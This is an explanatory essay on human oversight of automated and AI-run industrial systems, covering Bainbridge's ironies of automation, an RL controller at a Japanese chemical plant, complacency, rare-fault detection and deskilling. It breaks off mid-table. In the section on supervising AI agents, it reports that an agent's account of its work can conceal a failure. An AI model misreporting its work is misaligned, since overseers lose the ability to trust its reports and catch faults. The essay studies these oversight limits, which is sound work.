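# Can People Keep Control of AI-Run Industry, and Is Autonomous AI Riskier than Human Error?

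## What does it mean for people to oversee an automated industrial system?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor it and have the knowledge, time, authority and means to correct or stop it. For decades, machines in chemical plants, power stations, aircraft, trading firms and software companies have done part of the work while people set the goals, watch the results and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. More recently, companies have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI), and some of these systems choose actions that a person used to choose. This has revived an old worry that the people who remain may no longer be able to supervise much. It has also raised the newer question of whether an AI system acting on its own is more dangerous than the people it replaces, who make mistakes, hold biases and occasionally mean harm.

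### From operator to supervisor

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. An operator running one by hand reads the gauges, works out what the column is doing, decides whether a valve needs to move, and moves it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four similar functions, which are sensing, analysis, decision and action. A machine can take over each function separately and to a different extent. The degree of automation is the share of the four that the machine performs.

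Electronic sensors spare the operator the walk to the gauges. Software that flags an odd temperature trend does some of her analysis, and software that recommends a valve setting does some of her deciding. Once the machine also moves the valve, she has no regular part in running the column. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US aviation design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person formerly carried out. That definition is accurate but incomplete, because automation also changes what the person does, as Parasuraman and colleagues stress. The operator's new job is to watch the column, which takes a different skill from running it.

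The four functions are useful for describing a division of labour but not very good for predicting performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, a plant manager can know that the machine decides and the operator acts without knowing whether the operator will catch a fault.

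### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when each action waits for her approval. She is on the loop when the system acts while she watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody follows the system in real time. Autonomous AI is AI that chooses and carries out important actions without a person approving each one, but it can still have a person on the loop.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize writers on AI policy for treating "oversight" and "control" as the same thing. They reserve "control" for measures that work before or during operation, such as a programmed limit on how far a valve may open, or an operator who can shut the column down. They use "oversight" for measures that are part of governance or come after the fact, such as an audit, an accident review or a right of appeal. Control aims to prevent failures,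 while oversight mostly finds them, gets them repaired or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only through a control, so an auditor who discovers a wrongly set alarm doesn't prevent any harm until somebody resets it.

Oversight and control overlap more than these definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and intervenes, which many engineers would call control. In their example of a factory line, machinery makes a product and a human inspector rejects the bad pieces. The inspector oversees the machinery from outside, but she is also a control within the larger system that includes them both. Ordinary usage calls both roles human oversight, and it also includes an operator with her hand near the stop button. The distinction is useful mainly because it raises the question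 of whether the person can act before the harm occurs.

People often cannot oversee an automated system. Fuel injection in a car engine runs too fast for anyone to supervise it live, so engineers set its limits in advance. Changes to complex software are hard to oversee because even the developers often don't understand the effects. Manheim and Homewood also argue that an employee whose job is to approve a predetermined computation adds only the appearance of oversight to an automatic process. Oversight can also lapse without any change in the machine. A self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when the only passengers are children.

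One proposed measure of oversight, for use where no better one exists, multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. As an invented example, suppose operators watch 90% of a process, notice 80% of the faults in that part, and fix 75% of those in time. They then fix 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of all faults in time. A weakness in any one factor lowers the result, and putting a person in the control room does not by itself improve any of the three.

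### Controllers, agents and safety layers

What the operator supervises also matters, because "automation" covers machines that have little in common.

The conventional feedback controller in process plants is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It measures the error e(t), the gap between the target and the actual value, and computes a correction:

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(t) dt + K_d de(t)/dt

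The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants K and can read the rule. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, notes that such loops work poorly when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often. A second technique, advanced process control (APC), adds a mathematical model that predicts how the plant will respond and sends targets to the PID loops. APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material. In those conditions, experienced operators switch off the automatic control and run the plant manually.

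A learned controller gets its rule from training instead of from an engineer. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a score for what they want (a steady level and little steam, say), and an algorithm tries out actions until it finds a policy that scores well. The policy maps measurements to valve settings, so in operation it does the same job as a PID controller. But because its behaviour comes from training, engineers have to test it to find out what it will do in an unusual state.

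An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps with software tools or equipment, without instructions for each step. It might read a fault report, check the stock of spare parts and book a technician. An agent with access to several company systems has far more possible actions than a controller with two valves, whose small set of actions engineers can bound in advance.

An independent safety layer is a separate protective device that works even if the main controller fails. For example, an emergency shutdown cuts the feed when pressure passes a limit, whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network is running the column. But if the controller and the shutdown read the same pressure sensor, a faulty sensor gives both the wrong reading, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Likewise, an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, is independent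 only to the extent that it doesn't rely on the controller's equipment.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it. She points out that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave operators an arbitrary set of tasks, the ones they could not work out how to automate. Besides doing these tasks, operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

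An operator who has to take over from an automated system needs both physical skill and knowledge of the process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent enough time only monitoring may perform like a novice. Bainbridge argues that people build and retain knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

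A third requirement is an up-to-date understanding of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time for this. Automatic control has usually failed because something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to leave her with less skill and a heavier workload.

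People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

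When designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so a human supervisor cannot check it in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the supervisor's sense of what is acceptable is a doubtful standard. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an "impossible task".

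Bainbridge bases this argument on general findings about skill and attention, not on accident counts. Later experiments on attention and evidence of skill loss bear directly on its empirical premises. She does not conclude that oversight is hopeless. If shutting down is cheap and simple, she argues, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and stop it by hand. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. To preserve skill, she recommends some hands-on control in every shift or else simulator practice, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. The systems that least often need a person to intervene may therefore require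 the most spending on operator training.

### How far industry has gone by late 2026

A column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials, has gone through every stage from hand control to supervision. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Much of the plant was already highly automated, but operators at this column still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow could upset the balance, and PID and APC had not solved the problem.

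Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. They checked it against past operating data, including how it would have handled earlier problems, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months it only advised, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. Then the engineers connected it to the valves. Yokogawa reports that the controller ran this part of the process for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with basically no human intervention beyond monitoring. Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds in that time.

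| | Before the project | Six-month review | Closed loop, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Analysis | Operator | Controller; operator checks | Controller |
| Decision on the two valves | Operator | Controller proposes; operator accepts or rejects | Controller, within rule-based limits |
| Action | Operator enters settings | Operator enters settings | Controller |
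| Position of the person | Runs the valves | In the loop | On the loop |

ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR in April 2022, agreed to adopt the controller formally in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. In the companies' joint announcement, Yokogawa (2023) claims that the controller stayed stable as the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, that figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it isn't a saving for the whole plant. At a Yokogawa user conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of that talk.

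The evidence for all this comes from the company that sells the controller and the company that bought it. There is no obvious reason to doubt that the column runs, but the safety claim is weaker. Yokogawa infers that safety improves because removing manual inputs cuts workload and prevents human error, but neither of its announcements gives accident or near-miss counts from before and after the change.

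The arrangement does meet several of Bainbridge's conditions. Operators used to leave the valves alone for 15 minutes at a time, which suggests the process is slow enough for a person to think about. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, the control system works alongside emergency shutoff devices, and operators can switch the AI off. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". But switching it off means going back to adjusting the column's two valves by hand, in the same conditions that made the job hard before. After four years, fewer of the staff will have done that recently. Experienced operators judged the controller fit for use, and the company's production chief mentioned the retirement of experienced personnel as one of the industry's severe challenges.

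AI agents in industry mostly coordinate work around the equipment. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes them as deciding what needs attention, routing repairs, checking whether parts are in stock, and suggesting which technician to send. Programmable logic controllers and similar conventional automation still run the machinery.

Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor") describes a test at the Swedish research institute RISE in which AI agents had to monitor a simulated timber kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged. One scenario in one simulator can't establish how agents perform in general, but it gives one reason for caution because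 the AI monitors missed the slow, camouflaged kind of failure that worried Bainbridge.

People can keep control of an industrial site without being on it. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a group of three North Sea platforms that it will run from a control room onshore in Stavanger. Two of the platforms will normally have nobody aboard. Writing in POWER magazine, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the project, says that human operators should retain final authority and that fully autonomous operation remains "a long-term vision". His statement about autonomy is fairly credible because vendors have a strong incentive to promise more.

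A factory can count as an AI adopter without giving an AI system authority over any machine, so adoption figures need careful reading. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quotes a Chinese ministry official who puts AI adoption among the country's larger manufacturers above 30%. Global Times' *Firms unveil large models, agents at WMC in Hefei* (2026) reports the carmaker Chery's claim that its AI platform completes more than 14,000 work tasks a day, across research, purchasing, sales and service as well as production. In the same report, the industrial economist Pan Helin says that AI is for now better at "talking" than "doing". Managers elsewhere seem hesitant too. In a 2026 PwC survey cited in the National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take*, only 37% of operations leaders were comfortable letting agents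 carry out an entire process.

Automation has gone further in software production. AI now writes much of the code at some companies, and agents also test, deploy and maintain it. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review, attributes this to verifiability, because agents have spread furthest where a program can check the output by running it, and hardly at all into deciding what to build or how to structure it. A failed software test does little harm, and the agent can try again. At a chemical plant, an agent can fail and retry this safely only in a simulator.

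Even in software, people have kept fairly tight limits on agents. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed their production use at levels 1 to 3 of a six-level maturity scale, though four companies had experimental systems at higher levels. One barrier was that there was no accepted way to qualify a system whose output varies from run to run. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a larger study based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that teams get reliability more from the design of the surrounding system than from advances in the algorithms. Engineers at Yokkaichi took a similar approach when they put limits and safeguards around the controller.

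### Two separate questions

Whether oversight weakens and whether risk rises are separate questions, although people often argue as if an answer to one settled the other. A little arithmetic separates them. Let f be the number of dangerous faults a system produces in a year, c the share that people catch and correct in time, and h the average harm from a fault they miss. Expected harm is then

R = f × (1 − c) × h

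Suppose a manually run process produces 100 such faults a year and people correct 90% of them, so 10 get through. An automated replacement produces 10 faults, and its out-of-practice supervisors correct only half, so five get through. Oversight is much worse, but if h has not changed, the risk has halved. If supervisors still correct 90% but the company expands the automated system until it produces 300 faults a year, 30 get through. The risk is then three times that of the manual process, even though oversight has not declined. Harm per fault can also change independently, for instance if one controller runs fifty columns and a single error reaches all of them.

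The extreme case of weakened oversight is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they would reject. In that case, c is zero, and the outcome depends on what the system does and whether an independent safety layer still limits the damage.

The questions of control and risk also need different evidence. An automated plant can be safer than it has ever been even if its operators could no longer run it by hand, so accident rates can't replace simulator exercises as a test of the operators' ability, or the reverse as a test of the plant's safety. Assessing risk also requires a comparison with the faults of the human-run alternative. These include human error (any action or omission that departs from what the task required) and deliberate harm, whether people do it themselves or direct an AI system to do it.

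## Do people notice faults less often as machines become more reliable?

People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, but the best-known experiments don't show that people automatically pay less attention to a more reliable machine. At least three effects contribute. Attention fades during a long watch, people check a machine less once they count on it, and they often overlook things that seldom appear. These effects have different causes, so control room operators can avoid one and still be affected by another.

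### Attention during a long watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied fading attention at the request of Britain's Royal Air Force, which was worried about its radar operators. In his Clock Test, a simulated radar display, people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported the occasional double-length jump. In 1948 he reported that their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. He found a similar decline when people listened for sounds. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

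Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention makes the decline sound sudden and steep. Mackworth's figure shows a smaller decline, though even a small one matters if the missed signal indicates danger.

Watching a machine is also more tiring than it looks. In one driving experiment, people sat in a simulated partly automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They got worse at detecting them as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the wider research on such cars as mixed, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

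The vigilance decrement depends on time spent watching, and Mackworth's participants had no automation to rely on. A more reliable machine can worsen the decrement indirectly by leaving its supervisor with nothing to do but watch.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency means that people check a machine less when it has usually been right. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested for it in 24 adults using a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while a program watched four gauges and corrected most malfunctions. They knew that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

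Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The program caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants, and 9 (56.25%) in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. People with the alternating program soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the program missed. People with a consistent program caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant from the second block onwards. Average reliability was the same in the two conditions, so it can't explain the gap.

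Among people with a consistent program, whether the program was good or bad made no significant difference to how often they noticed faults. This counts against the usual claim that reliability breeds complacency. It suggests that people stop checking a machine that behaves predictably, even if it performs poorly. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The program was also much less reliable than anything a plant would install. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could still do damage at 99% reliability and above, but they didn't test this.

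The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a catastrophic failure. People who were used to a consistent program improved but never caught up with the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern among 40 participants, and probably overlaps with the earlier report. The gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program was consistent. Complacency in these experiments therefore looks like a way of coping with too much work by neglecting the task that a machine seems to be handling. Mackworth's participants instead had too little to do. An operator could face both problems in one shift if a quiet night ended with a burst of alarms.

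A closely related problem is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. An operator might close a valve because the software recommends it, even though a gauge beside her shows that it should stay open. She might also do nothing about a visible problem because the software has not raised an alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are prone to both effects, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. If so, telling operators to be careful is unlikely to help much.

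### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. The employee had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

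The NTSB gave the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also criticized Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut each car's crew from two people to one, which removed the person best placed to notice that the driver wasn't watching.

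The car was experimental and had not been shown to be safe, so the case fits the laboratory finding that people can become complacent about a fairly unreliable machine. It is harder to separate complacency from other causes, because attention may also fade on a monotonous drive, and looking at a phone breaks the rules. The crash does show that nominal supervision can provide no protection when it is needed. The employee had the authority and the means to brake, but she was not looking at the road for most of those 5.6 seconds.

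### Rare faults

Even people searching carefully miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

A baggage-screening game showed an even larger gap. Players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these ultra-rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players have less at stake than airport screeners, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that professional screeners and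 trained radiologists are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, helps to explain this. It separates how well a person can tell a target from a harmless object (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence she requires before she says "target" (her criterion, c, which has nothing to do with the c in the risk formula above). In the simplest version of the theory,

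hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an invented inspector with a sensitivity of 3. With a criterion of 0, she misses about 7% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the harmless objects. If she raises her criterion to 1, her misses go up to 31% and her false alarms fall to 0.6%. Her eyesight and skill have not changed. She has learned that the answer is nearly always "nothing there", and now wants more evidence before she says otherwise.

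Most of the research fits this account, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The paper also describes an important exception, a road-hazard experiment in which the rare-target effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells had a similar result. The likely reason is that most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An operator who investigates fifty alarms and finds nothing wrong each time gets much the same feedback.

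The rare-target effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. It is also unclear how well the laboratory figures apply to industry. In the comparisons Caruso and colleagues collected, targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time, while a dangerous fault in a well-run plant may appear once in several years. Many plant faults also trigger an alarm, so nobody has to search for them. The effect matters most for inspection work and for slow faults that never trigger an alarm.

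### Does more automation make recovery worse?

While these experiments mostly varied how often something went wrong, others have varied how much of the work the machine does. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing whether more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

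Because few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, Onnasch's team worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 would mean that performance always improved as automation increased. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again. People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although the experiments had conflicting results.

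Both main results support the trade-off, but a plant manager couldn't use tau to estimate how much worse her operators would do, because it reflects only the order of the results. The evidence on breakdowns also comes from just nine experiments, five of which had results clearly in the expected direction.

The trade-off looked much steeper when the machine went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured that performance, so the figure is a weak basis for designing a control room. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the process. By this account, the controller at Yokkaichi made the change when it began recommending valve settings, six months before it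 was allowed to move a valve.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, cites China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985 as an example of a bad recovery. The crew's reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet. Short periods of automation may not cause such harm. In a separate experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who returned to manual control after ten minutes of automation performed about as well as before.

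Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. They accept that Onnasch's team chose its experiments reasonably, but they did not find the trade-off in their own work with nuclear control-room crews. To explain this, they draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If a complex plant behaves in essentially unpredictable ways, researchers can't deduce how its operators will perform from experiments on simple tasks, and have to study the complex setting itself and draw design principles from that.

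The experiments differ from work in a nuclear plant. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, typically given a short training session. Nuclear operators have years of training, written procedures, alarms, and colleagues who may notice what they miss. The experiments also measured recovery after the automation had stopped completely, whereas a real controller may fail at only one part of its job while the rest of the plant's equipment keeps working.

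Still, the laboratory work shouldn't be dismissed. Onnasch's team saw no sign that the trade-off was different for experts, although only three of their experiments included any. Experiments with professional crews are expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small experiment can miss a real effect. The trade-off therefore seems real for a person working alone at a screen but unproven for a trained crew.

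### Supervising AI agents

That reading is not very reassuring about AI agents, because the person supervising one is often alone at a screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Such a user is still technically in the loop, since the agent can't continue without her click, but the click may give the company little evidence that she checked what she approved.

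Agents also produce far more material than a set of gauges. To judge an agent properly, a supervisor would have to follow its plan, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them and the results, often faster than she can read. People take shortcuts instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, as is neglecting a gauge that a program monitors.

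A more worrying difference is that someone supervising an agent often relies on the agent's own account of its work. In the flight simulation, participants could see the gauges for themselves, so a person who looked could catch the program's mistake. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that an agent's account can be misleading, for example when its report conceals a failure. Closer attention won't help much if the supervisor can't see evidence of the fault.

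Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their article is a position paper, not an experiment, and some of its evidence about coding agents comes from users describing their own boredom. That evidence is enough to show that approval fatigue exists, but not how many faulty actions people approve or whether they approve more of them as agents improve. A company could find out by planting known faults in an agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch.

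### When worse checking still lets fewer faults through

The number of faults that get through depends on how many the machine makes and what share of them people miss. For example, if a machine makes 1,000 faults in 10,000 actions and an alert supervisor misses 10% of them, 100 get through. If a more reliable machine makes only 10 faults in the same number of actions and a complacent supervisor misses 40% of them, 4 get through.

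If she stopped looking altogether, only 10 faults would get through. Someone who misses 10% of faults can get at most ten times worse, because by then she is missing all of them. So if a new machine makes less than a tenth as many faults as the old one, fewer will get past her however inattentive she becomes. This is a strong argument against judging a system only by how alert its supervisor is.

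The argument can still fail if the company uses the new machine much more or if the remaining faults do more harm, as in the last two rows below. One unit of harm is the average harm from a fault in the old machine.

| | Actions | Faults | Missed faults | Harm per missed fault | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, 10% missed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| New machine, 40% missed | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
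| New machine, used 50 times as much | 500,000 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| New machine, only severe faults left | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

Companies often buy a better machine so they can use it more, and in that case they at least get 50 times the work for twice the harm. Severe faults are the more serious problem. Engineers usually fix the frequent faults first because those are the ones they see, so the faults that remain are likely to be rare and strange. Some will be harmless, but others may be dangerous because nobody has seen them before and designed a safeguard.

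An average miss rate can hide this. Suppose that 9 of the 10 remaining faults are familiar and that the supervisor misses 8% of them, as players of the baggage game did with the more common items. The tenth is of a kind she has never seen, and she has a 73% chance of missing it, the players' rate for ultra-rare items. On average, she will miss 0.72 familiar faults and 0.73 unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar fault accounts for about half of her expected misses. If it can destroy the plant and the others only spoil a batch, it accounts for nearly all of the risk, and her good record on the familiar faults is almost no evidence of whether she would catch it.

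## Do operators lose the skills they need to take over?

Some operators do lose these skills, but it depends heavily on the skill, and the best-known evidence is weaker than its headline figure suggests. Deskilling can leave an operator who notices a fault in time not knowing what to do about it. She may have forgotten a skill she used to practise, or never learned it because the machine was already doing the work when she joined. The plant may also lose the last few people who understood the process, which weakens the organisation even if nobody's own skill has declined. A refresher course may be enough for someone who has forgotten a skill, but only if the plant can still find someone to teach it.

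### Which skills fade

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three things an overseer can contribute, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, she takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she recognises that the AI is behaving badly and decides whether to override it. In what the paper calls synergy, she steps in when the AI is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

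Operators who take over the column at Yokkaichi go back to setting the valves by hand. To detect an error, they need to know roughly what the settings should be. Both tasks require little dexterity but do require judgement, which seems to be the skill operators lose.

Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots, who have supervised automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much of the flying the automation did. In the most demanding condition, the pilots flew by hand from raw instrument readings, without the display that normally shows them where to steer.

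According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), the pilots remained good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that supports hand flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. AINonline (2014) linked this problem to pilots relying heavily on the computers and letting their minds wander. This suggests that a pilot who follows what the automation is doing may keep some of these skills without flying by hand.

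Casner's team tested only sixteen pilots, and tested each at only one point in a career, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. The pattern does agree with research from the 1970s, in which pilots who took a break from flying mostly kept the motor skills they had learned well, while their memory for procedures, their calculations and their sense of position got significantly worse within a few months. A NASA presentation gives the same rule of thumb, that hand-eye skills last if they were once learned well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps needs regular practice. This supports only half of Bainbridge's argument, since she expected manual control to decay as well.

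Operators of a reliable machine go much longer than a few months between takeovers. Suppose a plant has five shift crews and a controller that needs a human takeover once a month. Each crew handles one about every five months. If engineers improve the controller until it needs a takeover only once every two years, each crew waits ten years on average, and an operator might handle three in her career.

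### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, described the sequence in its 2012 final report. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The captain was on a rest break. One of the two copilots took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

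The copilots in the crash may never have learned to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The BEA found that neither had been trained to do so, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings at that altitude. They also had little chance to learn on the job, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot. The BEA's findings fit this explanation better than the common claim that the crash proves automation erodes flying skill.

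The cockpit was also confusing, because the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became very low and could come back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The crash is good evidence that a handover can fail within minutes in an otherwise sound aircraft, but weak evidence that these pilots had lost skills, because nobody knows how well they would have coped ten years earlier.

### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

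The evidence from medicine is more direct, because hospitals routinely count what their doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The software was active only on some days, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 done without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance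 alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

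For age alone to explain the drop, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall from about 65% to 37%, since adenomas turned up in 35.6% of them and in 14.8% of younger patients. The real change was much smaller (the median age went from 62 to 59), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients were examined or how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for these factors. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly reflect the end of an unusually good few months.

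The study drew several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

Two larger studies have since found no general decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a rougher measure that needs no laboratory test.

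| Doctors | What they found | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
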